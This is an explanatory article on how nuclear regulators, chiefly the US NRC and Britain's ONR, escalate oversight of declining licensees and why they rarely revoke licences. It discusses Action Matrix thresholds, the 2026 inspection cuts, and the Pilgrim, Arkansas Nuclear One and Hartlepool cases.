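# Escalated oversight of declining nuclear operators, and why their licences are rarely revoked

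## What a nuclear operating licence does and what a regulator can do to it

A nuclear operating licence is the legal permission to run a reactor or another nuclear facility. A national regulator grants the licence after examining the plant and the applicant, attaches conditions to it, inspects the site, and can change, suspend or withdraw it. The licence holder, called the licensee, is usually an electricity company and sometimes an arm of the state.

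When a licensee gets worse at running its plant, the regulator can respond in many ways short of revocation, the permanent withdrawal of the licence. Escalated oversight means any of those responses that goes beyond routine inspection.

The regulator in the United States is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974. It oversees 94 licensed power reactors, which generate about 20% of the country's electricity (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Great Britain's regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public corporation since 2014. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority began work in September 2012, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 had discredited its predecessors.

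### What the licence permits and what it demands

A licence covers named activities at a named installation, and its conditions can cover almost everything the licensee does there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many governments use as the basis for their own rules. Its draft guide, *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), lists twenty matters that licence conditions should cover where they apply. Some concern equipment, such as the reactor's operating limits. Many concern the organisation, including its staffing, money, insurance, management and even its safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how people there weigh safety against production and cost.

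Under the same draft guide, the regulator should confirm before granting a licence that the applicant has competent managers and staff, a workable structure and adequate resources, including, where applicable, the money to dismantle the plant. It should repeat these checks before the licence is renewed or transferred to another company. Between checks, the licence stays in force even as managers leave, budgets shrink and owners change.

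Countries write licence conditions in different styles. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, describes the approach of the United States and France as rule-based, meaning that the regulator requires a specific method. In Britain, the regulator sets a goal and the licensee chooses how to meet it. A standard British site licence has 36 conditions, most of which require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements" for some aspect of safety. An inspector who suspects decline must therefore judge whether arrangements that were adequate five years ago still are, and the licensee may disagree in good faith.

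### Why the licensee answers for safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty, obliges each member state to place prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear installation on the licence holder. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, explains how the United States does this. According to the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the licensee keeps prime responsibility throughout the lifetime of the facility and cannot delegate it. Designers, builders and contractors have duties of their own, but they cannot take over the licensee's responsibility. An organisation that ran a facility without a licence would still be responsible for its safety.

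The licensee holds prime responsibility for safety for mostly practical reasons. Its staff are in the control room day and night, and it decides whom to hire, which repairs to pay for this year and when to stop the reactor because of a doubtful reading. The regulator sees only a sample of this work. British law starts from a similar idea, which the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce states as a rule: those who create risks are responsible for managing them. A regulator that directed the daily running of a plant would also lose its independence, because it would soon be inspecting its own decisions. The licensee could then answer for any failure by pointing to an inspector's approval. The IAEA draft rules out that excuse by stating that complying with the regulator's requirements does not relieve the licensee of prime responsibility.

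The arrangement depends on the licensee's competence, and the regulator has no direct substitute when that competence fails. It can demand, forbid and punish, but somebody at the plant has to do the work. US law contains an exception for extreme cases. The Atomic Energy Act, part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, allows the NRC to order that the government take possession of a plant whose licence the NRC has revoked and have it run for as long as public need requires, with compensation for its use.

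### Why shutting a reactor does not end the hazard

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. The fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the particles that sustain it, but the rods do not affect the decay.

This leftover heat is called decay heat. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives typical figures of about 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, with a much slower fall after that. A large power reactor runs at about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so even 1% is 30 megawatts (Touran, 2011). Pumps have to carry that heat away. If they fail for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material outside the plant. So a shut reactor needs electricity,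 water, working equipment and trained people on shift, especially in the first hours and days.

Spent fuel remains for far longer. Licensees first keep it in pools, where the water cools it and shields workers, and can later move it into dry casks. Some of what it contains stays hazardous for thousands of years. The NRC considers storage in pools or casks safe for 100 years or more, but someone must be responsible for the fuel throughout. In the United States, storage has lasted longer than planned because the federal government never built the underground repository that was to take the fuel. Several plants finished dismantling in the 1990s with their fuel still on site. In such cases, owners may sell cleaned land and keep a small parcel, under licence, for the fuel, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants*.

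Years of operation also make the reactor vessel and nearby pipework radioactive and contaminate other surfaces. Decommissioning removes this radioactive material until the site is clean enough for the regulator to end the licence. US rules allow 60 years for it. The operator cannot abandon the plant, because the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Decommissioning* warns that an abandoned plant could degrade and become a radiological hazard.

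A nuclear site therefore needs a competent operator with money and legal duties even when it sells no electricity. The money is the weak point. In 2022 the NRC put the usual cost of decommissioning at $300 million to $400 million. A US licensee must arrange these funds before it starts the reactor, but about 70% of licensees were allowed to build up the fund over the plant's working life. If such a plant closes early, it stops earning before the fund has had its full time to grow.

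### Ways a licence can change or end

When people say a regulator "pulls a licence", they may mean any of several actions, which affect the site very differently. The table uses invented examples to show the differences.

| | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | The regulator changes the terms, and the licence continues. | New earthquake data lead the regulator to add a condition requiring stronger pipe supports. |
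| Suspension | The regulator withdraws permission to operate for a time. The licence and its safety duties remain. | The regulator orders a reactor to stay shut until the licensee has retrained its control-room crews. |
| Revocation | The regulator withdraws the licence permanently. | The regulator discovers that the licensee lied about a safety matter in its application, and takes the licence away. |
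| Surrender | The licensee gives up the licence, or the part of it that allows operation. | A company closes a plant that loses money and hands back its authority to run it. |
| Expiry | The term of the licence runs out. | A 40-year licence reaches its last day, and the owner has not asked for more time. |
| Refusal to renew | The licensee asks for a further term and the regulator says no. | An owner wants 20 more years, but has no adequate plan for managing an ageing reactor vessel. |

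A regulator can let a licence expire or refuse to renew it only if the licence has an end date. US operating licences have one, but British site licences run indefinitely, so ONR has no renewal date at which it could quietly let a poor operator's licence lapse. ONR relies instead on a periodic review, usually every ten years, of each plant's safety case. The safety case is the licensee's documented argument that it understands and controls the hazards.

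The two countries also differ in how a company gives up its licence. A US company that permanently closes a reactor certifies to the NRC that it has stopped operating and, separately, that it has removed the fuel. After the second certification, it may no longer run the reactor or load fuel, but it keeps the licence, which now allows it to possess and dismantle the radioactive plant. The licence remains in force past its expiry date until the NRC ends it in writing. A British licensee may surrender its licence without ONR's agreement once it no longer uses the site for anything that requires a licence.

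None of these routes by itself releases the organisation from its obligations. ONR can revoke a licence and a licensee can surrender one, but neither ends what British law calls the period of responsibility, during which the former licensee stays liable for harm from the site and the authorities can direct it to take precautions. That period ends only when ONR is satisfied that nothing on the site poses any danger from radiation. Similarly, under the US NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide 2*, even a final order to cease operations, which stops a plant permanently, does not reduce the licensee's duty to comply with its licence. The IAEA draft advises every regulator to hold the licensee to its prime responsibility after expiry, suspension or revocation, unless the regulator specifies otherwise.

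Revoking a licence takes away the right to operate and the income from selling electricity, but it leaves the fuel, the contamination and most of the duties with the organisation that the regulator has just judged unfit.

### What a regulator can do about an operator in decline

Decline here means a gradual loss of safety performance in an organisation that remains fully licensed. It differs from an accident, which happens on a date and has a sequence that investigators can reconstruct, and from a faulty part, such as a cooling pump that fails and has to be replaced. An operator is in decline when the pump fails for the third time because managers keep postponing its maintenance, the repair backlog has doubled in two years, and technicians have stopped reporting problems because nobody acts on the reports. This may go on for years without any one event serious enough to put the licence in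 question.

A regulator that recognises the pattern can choose among these responses, from mildest to strongest:

1. More inspection: inspectors come more often, stay longer and look for the causes behind individual faults.
2. Recorded commitments: the licensee promises particular repairs or reforms, and the regulator puts the promises on record.
3. Binding orders: the regulator requires or forbids something with the force of law.
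4. Fines: the licensee pays a penalty for breaking a requirement.
5. Shutdown: the reactor stops, by agreement or by order, and stays off until the regulator accepts a restart.
6. Change of operator: new managers or a different company take over the running of the plant.
7. Revocation: the regulator withdraws the licence for good.

This sequence of measures is only approximate. A large utility may find a fine easier to bear than an order to rebuild a cooling system, and a regulator can combine measures or skip some of them. The NRC, for instance, may issue an order instead of a fine or in addition to one. Orders take the regulator more effort than letters. A US licensee that receives an order can ask for a hearing, then appeal to the commissioners who head the NRC, then go to a federal court of appeals. The order normally takes effect only after the licensee has had 30 days to request the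 hearing, though the NRC can make it effective immediately if it decides that public health and safety require it.

Recent enforcement in the US has been relatively mild. From 2022 through 2024, the NRC took 30 significant enforcement actions against operating power reactors. All 30 were notices of violation, which identify the broken requirement and oblige the licensee to correct the problem. None carried a fine, and the NRC issued no orders. These figures cover a short period, and they don't show whether the NRC was reluctant to go further or found no worse violations. Policy also partly explains the absence of fines. For violations found in its ordinary reactor inspections, the NRC normally fines only those that are wilful, could impede its work as regulator or have actual consequences.

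US procedure may also be changing. An executive order of 23 May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and guidance within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. But the powers to modify, suspend and revoke licences come from statute, so only Congress can remove them.

Revoking a licence is a regulator's strongest legal power, but regulators hardly ever use it against an operator in decline. They rely on weaker measures, most of which leave that operator in charge of the plant.

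## Recognising that a licensed operator is declining

The evidence that an operator is getting worse usually comes in small pieces, and the regulator must decide when there is enough of it. At the NRC, senior officials once decided this largely by judgement. Since 2000 the NRC has relied mainly on fixed thresholds, which it relaxed in 2015 and again in 2026.

### The Watch List

In the 1990s the NRC wrote an overall assessment of each plant every one to two years. Its senior managers also met twice a year to discuss the plants that worried them and put the worst on a Watch List. Being listed usually brought a plant more inspections and a lot of bad publicity.

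The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined this system in *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* (1997). It found that the NRC listed plants late and inconsistently. The NRC had no precise criteria for listing a plant, and it had recognised about half of the listed plants as poor performers long before it listed them. Officials discussed Salem in New Jersey and Millstone in Connecticut for three to four years before adding them. Cooper, in Nebraska, closed for nine months in 1994 and 1995 because of long-standing failures in its safety systems, but never appeared on the list. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen found ten unlisted plants whose performance data resembled those of listed ones.

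The NRC had often seen the problems and let them continue. Of the 43 deficiencies that it required Salem's owner to address before restarting the reactors, 38 had existed while the plant was operating. GAO thought that NRC officials tolerated such problems because they trusted the plants' backup systems and believed the licensees' promises. Several current and former inspectors also told GAO that they could not easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one. A fixed threshold helps more with the tolerance of known problems than with the difficulty of judging safety. It obliges officials to act once a plant crosses it, but inspectors still have to find the evidence.

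In April 2000 the NRC introduced its present system, the Reactor Oversight Process. The old ratings had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

### From an observation to a colour

The process divides a plant's performance into reactor safety, radiation safety and security, and divides these areas further into seven "cornerstones". One of them, mitigating systems, covers the equipment that limits the harm when something goes wrong. The NRC judges each cornerstone using inspection findings and performance indicators.

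Findings come mostly from baseline inspection, the minimum programme that every operating reactor receives. At least two resident inspectors work at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. When inspectors find that a licensee has not met a requirement or standard, they first decide whether the problem is more than minor. The licensee must correct minor violations too, but inspectors normally leave them out of their reports. The NRC gives every other finding a colour that shows its safety significance.

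For most reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the deficiency increases core damage frequency. Analysts calculate this with a model of the plant that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. They run the model with and without the deficiency and take the difference.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | Significance, in the NRC's current wording |
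|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

A finding's colour depends on how long the fault lasted as well as how severe it was. Suppose a broken backup generator adds 5 in 100,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage while it is broken. If it is broken for a tenth of the year, the increase averaged over the year is 5 in 1,000,000, and the finding is White. If it is broken for the whole year, the finding is Yellow. Some findings, such as those about security or emergency planning, don't fit this kind of model, so the NRC applies set decision rules to them.

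Performance indicators are figures that the licensee reports every quarter, and they use the same four colours. One indicator counts unplanned scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns, and turns White above three per 7,000 hours of operation.

The NRC also looks for common causes behind findings and sorts these causes into three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, the licensee's ability to find and fix its own problems, and the freedom of staff to raise safety concerns. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a site has a cross-cutting theme if a year's inspections produce at least 20 findings linked to human performance or 12 linked to finding and fixing problems. Inspectors' managers check for these themes twice a year. If they find the same theme in three checks in a row, which together cover two years of findings, they declare a cross-cutting issue in that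 area. The NRC may then ask the licensee for an assessment of its safety culture. A cross-cutting issue does not by itself change the plant's overall rating.

### From colours to a column

That rating is a column in the Action Matrix, the NRC's grid of five performance levels. A plant in Column 1 receives only baseline inspection, and each higher column brings closer scrutiny. White, Yellow and Red results count as "inputs" until the licensee passes a follow-up inspection. On 14 May 2026 the NRC changed how it adds up these inputs. The table compares the new criteria with those in the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*.

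| | October 2024 | Since 14 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | One or two Whites in a broad area | Any number of Whites |
| Column 3 | Three Whites at once in the same cornerstone or broad area, or one Yellow | One Yellow |
| Column 4 | Several Yellows, one Red, two degraded cornerstones at once, or one cornerstone degraded for more than five quarters alongside further White inputs | Several Yellows or one Red |

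Under the older rules, a cornerstone was "degraded" if it had three Whites or one Yellow. Under the new rules, White findings that the licensee identified itself also don't count, so a plant with only such findings stays in Column 1. Column 5 has no numerical threshold under either version. It is for plants whose licensee the NRC no longer trusts to operate safely, and these plants are not allowed to run.

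The NRC had already loosened its criteria before the 2026 revision. In December 2015 it began requiring three White inputs in one cornerstone, rather than two, to put a plant in Column 3. In 2023 it dropped the rule that every finding counts for at least four quarters, so a licensee that quickly passes its follow-up inspection can now clear its record sooner.

A hypothetical example shows the combined effect. In February, a backup generator fails to start because mechanics fitted the wrong part. In May, a cooling pump breaks down because nobody replaced a worn bearing. In August, an inspector discovers that operators left a valve closed for weeks. All three problems fall under the mitigating systems cornerstone. The NRC rates each one White, and the licensee has not yet passed a follow-up inspection on any of them.

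| Rules in force | After February | After May | After August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2015 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| December 2015 to May 2026 | Column 2 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| Since May 2026 | Column 2 | Column 2 | Column 2 |

A fourth or fifth White would make no difference today. The NRC still expects the licensee to look for a common cause when several Whites fall in one cornerstone, but it does the deeper inspection, which includes questions about safety culture, only for plants in Column 3.

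The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) gave two reasons for the change. First, White findings are of limited significance, so several should not count as much as a Yellow. Second, no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating Whites since 2015, so the rule seemed to make little practical difference.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Three White findings that each add 5 in 1,000,000 to the frequency of core damage add 15 in 1,000,000 together, which would be Yellow as a single finding. If the faults exist at the same time, the total may be higher, because one piece of faulty equipment may be the backup for another. Three failures in one area may also share a cause, such as poor maintenance, that is not apparent from any single finding.

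On the second reason, Commissioner Bradley Crowell wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the absence of such cases might mean the system was working as intended. The NRC also made Column 3 harder to reach in December 2015, so it is not surprising that fewer plants have reached it since.

Crowell voted against the change but supported ignoring White findings that licensees identify themselves. The staff hoped that exemption would encourage licensees to look for serious problems, and estimated that about 20% of White findings over the previous decade might have qualified. The Commission approved both changes on 26 January 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

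The revision also narrowed the criteria for Column 4, though this attracted less notice and staff had described them as unchanged. Under the older rules, a plant also moved to Column 4 if it had a Yellow and a White input open together and the cornerstone stayed degraded for more than five quarters. Such a plant now stays in Column 3. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, entered Column 4 in 2015 on White inputs alone, which is no longer possible.

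### The cut in baseline inspection

On 25 March 2026 the Commission approved a much smaller baseline inspection programme. The existing programme took about 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. Combined with changes from 2025 and then-proposed cuts to security inspections, the vote reduces baseline hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If that percentage applies evenly, such a site would receive about 1,250 hours a year.

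Some of the savings come from merging overlapping procedures and checking fewer items under each one. Staff proposed cutting engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to 175, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* explains. The commissioners went further and scheduled the 175-hour inspection once every three years, an average of 58 hours a year. They also approved a higher threshold for recording a problem as more than minor.

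The staff's case rests on 25 years of improving results across US reactors:

- The yearly number of "precursors", events or equipment faults that bring a reactor measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60%.
- Scrams since 2020 have averaged roughly half their level in the first five years of the process, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than Green have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.
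- Performance indicators worse than Green fell by 86% between the same two periods.

Inspection hours had fallen only about 7% from 2,165 in 2000. The NRC staff concluded that better performance justified less inspection, but acknowledged that they could not determine from the data exactly how many hours are needed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also required the NRC to find efficiencies, and the May 2025 executive order directed it to revise the process to reduce unnecessary burdens.

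All the commissioners whose votes are discussed here approved the cut in some form, but two had substantial reservations. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* calls the comparison of hours somewhat misleading, because the programme had grown to nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012 before shrinking again. The heavier inspection in those years may have contributed to the improvement that staff now cite as a reason to inspect less. Crowell also recalled a lesson from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission directed staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as resources shift from oversight to licensing.

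In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) feared that making so many changes at once could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. Marzano also worried about the workload of resident inspectors, who take over some work from regional specialists. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90% of full staffing, though the NRC judged this an improvement on earlier years.

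The commissioners rejected one of the staff's proposed cuts, which would have abolished the team inspection of how well each licensee finds and corrects its own problems. Commissioner David Wright argued in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that resident inspectors could not supply the fresh view of an outside team. The inspection remains, but it takes place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four. Crowell and Marzano also wanted engineering inspections to stay annual, but the majority overruled them.

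Two members of Congress have also criticised the NRC's reforms under the executive order, which include changes to reactor oversight. On 18 September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman about the reforms as a whole (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the reforms' cumulative effect, and were particularly concerned about proposed new radiation rules. They also requested the staff's internal dissents. They gave no evidence that safety had already suffered, but asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped.

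### How early the method can detect decline

Serious findings tend to come late. NRC staff reviewed the 84 findings worse than Green from 2015 to 2024, fewer than one per reactor. About 65% came to light when equipment visibly failed, when inspectors followed up events, or when resident inspectors reviewed how the licensee had handled known problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, and apparently none of the 84 came from routine engineering inspections.

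Marzano concluded that engineering inspections are worthwhile because they measure how close equipment is to failing, which means that most findings are minor and the licensee can fix the fault before it matters. On that view, a White or Yellow finding often means that earlier checks missed something. Assigning the colour also takes time. In one of the NRC's examples, inspectors report a possible violation in March and the NRC settles on Yellow near the end of June. It then backdates the plant's new column to 1 January, which corrects the record but can't bring the extra scrutiny forward. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had good ratings shortly before workers found severe damage to its reactor vessel in 2002.

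The number of findings also depends on how much inspection takes place. Green findings fell to a low in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic restricted inspections, and rose from 2021 to 2024 as inspections recovered. This swing was much larger for problems that inspectors had to discover than for those that equipment failures exposed. NRC staff reported this pattern and gave Green findings less weight in their case for the 38% cut in inspection hours. After that cut, a fall in findings could mean that plants have improved or that inspectors are spending less time looking for problems.

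The higher threshold for recording problems adds to the uncertainty. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Commissioner Douglas Weaver expected fewer Green findings in public reports but no loss of effective oversight. Licensees must still correct the violations that inspectors no longer document. Crowell noted that an unknown share of problems will now appear only in the licensee's own records. This matters most for cross-cutting issues, because inspectors will record fewer findings but a theme still requires 20 or 12 in a year. In January the Commission told staff to reconsider those numbers, but the May rules kept them.

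Safety culture is the hardest thing to score because inspectors see it mainly through its results, yet its erosion often precedes serious events, as Marzano observed. The NRC used to sort the causes of findings into 23 detailed categories, and six findings in the same category within a year were enough for a theme. It now uses only the three broad areas, after staff argued that the detailed categories were subjective and took too much time. The simpler scheme should produce fewer disputes, but it also discards information. Six findings that all pointed to the same weakness in training would once have been enough for a theme, but they now count as only six of the 20 needed for one in human performance.

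National averages are a poor guide to how closely to inspect each plant, because decline happens at one plant at a time. Most of the staff's evidence, however, describes the whole US fleet. GAO found in 1997 that the industry's overall performance was good and improving while some plants remained chronically poor, and the same could be true again. The Commission has said that it could increase inspection if performance falls significantly. Scrams and precursors would give some warning that does not depend on inspectors, but they too are signs that something has already gone wrong.

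Defenders of fixed thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds protect against favouritism and that the Watch List was worse. Under the Watch List, similar plants received different treatment and officials could postpone a decision for years. Today a licensee can work out in advance how the NRC will respond to a Yellow finding, and outsiders can check whether the NRC followed its own rules. A licensee may appeal against a colour, but the finding counts while the appeal is pending. NRC managers may depart from the prescribed response only if the agency's top staff official approves, and they must publish their reasons. Even then, they cannot move the plant to a different column.

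Fixed thresholds work only for what they count. David Lochbaum (2013), in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a critical commentary on the NRC, objected that the Action Matrix ignored known fire-safety violations at dozens of reactors that were moving to a newer standard, while other plants received findings for smaller lapses. The NRC can also relax the thresholds for every licensee at once, and will soon be able to do so less formally. Under the January decision, once the current review is complete, staff will inform the Commission of changes that now need its approval. One commissioner argued in a published vote that staff had earned this trust. Morgan Lewis notes that some of these notifications may never become public.

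## Raising the level of inspection

When a regulator recognises that an operator is declining, it usually begins by inspecting more. In the United States, a plant's column in the Action Matrix determines what the extra inspection covers. In Britain, ONR decides site by site, and in 2026 it responded to one worsening station by suspending some inspections.

### What the NRC adds in each column

A plant in Column 2, 3 or 4 receives a supplemental inspection on top of the baseline programme, under NRC procedure 95001, 95002 or 95003 respectively. The licensee investigates its own failings, and inspectors judge the investigation. The NRC does more of its own investigating in the higher columns. The table summarises the NRC's rules of May 2026.

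| | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 95001 | 95002 | 95003 |
| What inspectors examine | The licensee's explanation of each White result and its repairs | The same for more serious results, plus the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends | The full range of the plant's problems, including its safety culture |
| Outside view of safety culture | None | An independent assessment, if the NRC asks for one | A third-party assessment |
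| Who discusses the results with the licensee | A branch chief or division director, possibly by telephone | The head of the NRC's regional office, normally in public | The NRC's top staff official, normally in public |

If a backup generator fails because mechanics fitted the wrong part, inspectors following procedure 95001 check whether the licensee knows why the mechanics used that part. They also check whether it has looked for the same part in its other generators, and for different errors with the same cause, such as wrong pump seals fitted because storeroom labels are out of date. The licensee must also have made repairs that will last. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) sets out these aims. If the licensee fails the inspection, the inspectors come back.

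In Column 3, the licensee must also consider whether its safety culture contributed to the problem. If inspectors conclude that it did and the licensee missed this, the NRC may request an independent assessment. "Independent" here means only that the assessors have had no responsibility for what they are assessing, so they may come from the company's head office or another of its plants. In Column 4, the NRC expects a third-party assessment, whose assessors must come from outside the licensee's organisation. The NRC then either assesses the safety culture itself or checks the third party's methods and relies on its results.

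A licensee in Column 4 is also expected to meet the commissioners, normally within six months, to explain its plans. The commissioners may invite a licensee that has spent three years in Column 3 to do the same.

Column 4 is harder to leave than the others. The NRC issues a confirmatory action letter, which records what the licensee has agreed to do, and the plant stays in the column until inspectors have verified those actions, even if it has no White, Yellow or Red results left. NRC managers also look for evidence that the improvement is real, for instance that new events do not reveal the same weaknesses and that the improvement programme has produced results for some time. According to the NRC's guidance, this typically takes longer than several quarters.

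For up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4, the NRC may add up to 200 hours of inspection. At a typical two-reactor site, that would add about 8% to the roughly 2,500 baseline hours due over the same period after the 2026 cuts.

The reactor can keep running throughout. Inspectors may do part of the 95003 inspection early to help the NRC decide whether continued operation is acceptable, and the NRC can order a shutdown at any point. But the only regulatory action it must take in Column 4 is to issue the letter.

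### Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim

Two plants owned by the utility Entergy entered Column 4 in 2015, for very different reasons.

At Arkansas Nuclear One, a temporary crane collapsed on 31 March 2013 while lifting a generator component weighing about 500 tons. The accident killed one worker, injured eight and cut off outside power to one of the two reactors. The NRC issued a Yellow finding for each reactor. In January 2015 it issued further Yellow findings for inadequate flood protection, and in March it moved both reactors to Column 4. The main 95003 inspection took place in early 2016. The plant returned to Column 1 in June 2018, after three years and three months, and still operates.

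Pilgrim's problems were less dramatic. In 2013 the reactor had too many unplanned shutdowns, some complicated by equipment failures, and two performance indicators turned White. Inspectors who followed up in late 2014 found that Entergy had not properly dealt with the causes, so the NRC kept both inputs open. In September 2015 the NRC issued a third White because Entergy had failed to recognise and repair a faulty relief valve, needed to lower the reactor's pressure. This moved Pilgrim to Column 4.

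Six weeks later Entergy announced that it would close Pilgrim by June 2019, largely because the plant was losing money. The NRC did its 95003 inspection in three stages between January 2016 and January 2017, with about 20 inspectors in the last stage. In December 2016 the NRC accidentally sent a campaigner an internal email in which the team's leader wrote that the plant seemed overwhelmed just by trying to run. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019, after three and a half years, and closed permanently on 31 May, so it had less than three months to show that the improvement would last.

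The same three White inputs would lead to a much milder response today:

| Criteria | Pilgrim's column |
|---|---|
| In force in September 2015 | Column 4 |
| October 2024 edition | Column 3 |
| Since 14 May 2026 | Column 2 |

Pilgrim's first two Whites had kept a cornerstone degraded for more than five quarters when Pilgrim received a third. The 2024 criteria would have put the plant in Column 3, because all three Whites were in the same broad area. Today Pilgrim would receive only a 95001 inspection, without a third-party assessment of its safety culture or a meeting with the commissioners.

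The NRC staff's argument that White findings matter little fits Pilgrim poorly. Entergy had already failed to correct known problems by the 2014 inspection, and what the team leader saw two years later suggests that a deeper inspection was warranted. Arkansas Nuclear One, with its several Yellow findings, would still reach Column 4 under the current criteria. Those criteria raise oversight much more for a serious failure than for repeated failure to fix smaller problems.

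### ONR's attention levels

ONR assigns each site one of three attention levels: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. It numbers them from 3, the lowest, to 1, and grades sites separately for safety, security, safeguards and transport, according to the BBC's *What is happening at Hartlepool Power Station?* Safeguards means accounting for nuclear material so that nobody can divert it to weapons. EDF, the French state-owned company that runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations, is under significantly enhanced attention for cyber security across its British nuclear business, according to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

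ONR sets the level for safety by judging the site's overall performance, including nuclear safety and the ordinary health and safety of its workers. Unlike the NRC, it does not count coloured findings. It can therefore respond to a pattern of small failures that would leave an American plant in Column 2, but outsiders cannot predict when it will.

An attention level has no legal force. ONR describes it as a reflection of the effort it is putting into a site, and changing the level does not alter the licence or its conditions. To compel a licensee to act, ONR has to use a separate power, such as an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for correcting a breach of the law. When ONR raised Hartlepool to the highest level in March 2026, it informed EDF by letter and called the station's managers to a "holding to account" meeting. It issued no enforcement notices or enforcement letters that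 quarter.

### Hartlepool, 2025 and 2026

Hartlepool, in north-east England, has two gas-cooled reactors that began generating in 1983. ONR moved it to enhanced attention for safety in April 2025. ONR's *Nuclear site moved into enhanced regulatory attention* attributes the move to concerns about workers' health and safety, the number of incidents, and the way EDF was producing its safety cases. By then, ONR had reviewed an improvement plan from EDF and was confident that it would address these concerns.

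It did not do so in the following year. An unplanned outage kept both reactors out of service for almost a year, which ONR says slowed the improvement work. By August 2025 ONR had served an improvement notice after escaping steam damaged a worker's hearing. In November two technicians went to hospital as a precaution after they disconnected a joint and pressurised hydraulic oil sprayed out. That incident led to another notice.

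In December inspectors examined how EDF was managing the station, and their report, ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026), rated it Red overall. On ONR's scale, Red means a major failure to comply with a required standard, whereas the NRC's colours measure the risk of core damage. Staff turnover, changes of senior managers and long outages had left the station with less knowledge and experience. Senior managers had not shown that they were controlling the resulting risks, and EDF had no adequate assessment of those risks. ONR also advised EDF to reduce its many improvement plans to one that it had the time and people to carry out. The plan in which ONR had expressed confidence in April had evidently grown into more than the station could deliver.

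On 24 March 2026 ONR announced that Hartlepool was now under significantly enhanced attention. It added a second experienced inspector and had both inspectors spend more time at the station, where they observed meetings, decisions and managers' work on the plant. It also suspended the formal safety inspections planned until July.

### Whether the pause was sound

ONR said it suspended the inspections because EDF needed to concentrate on its improvement plan and on returning the reactors to service, and because ONR's other work at the site supported the view that Hartlepool remained safe to operate. The Environment Agency, which regulates the station's discharges and waste, also stepped back to let EDF concentrate on the plan.

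There is a good case for the pause. After the December inspection, ONR already knew what was wrong with the station's management, and it would probably have learned little by inspecting the same subject again. Preparing for an inspection also takes up the time of managers and engineers, and Hartlepool was short of experienced ones. ONR kept all its legal powers and could still inspect without warning.

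However, inspectors who observe meetings may miss problems that a planned inspection would find. In February, before the pause, a specialist inspected Hartlepool's emergency arrangements and found that the station had trained too few people for some emergency roles. The specialist rated the arrangements Amber, the middle of ONR's three ratings. EDF's *Hartlepool Power Station Local Community Liaison Committee* (2026) records the station director telling a public meeting that someone might therefore be on call one week in three instead of one in six, but that the rota had always been covered.

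The timing is also a concern, because a less experienced workforce was bringing reactors back into service after almost a year. ONR wanted to free EDF's staff for work that included the restart, but an outside check is particularly useful at such a time. ONR did support workshops where staff prepared for the risks of running the station again.

ONR's *Hartlepool* (2026), a separate inspection report with the same title, describes an unannounced visit in May. It found that staff leaving the radiation-controlled area were not checking their belongings for contamination rigorously enough. The inspector concluded that standards had slipped partly because of behaviour and culture. EDF responded immediately, and the inspector did not raise a formal regulatory issue. The inspector also saw senior leaders holding people to account more effectively, mainly because of two new managers.

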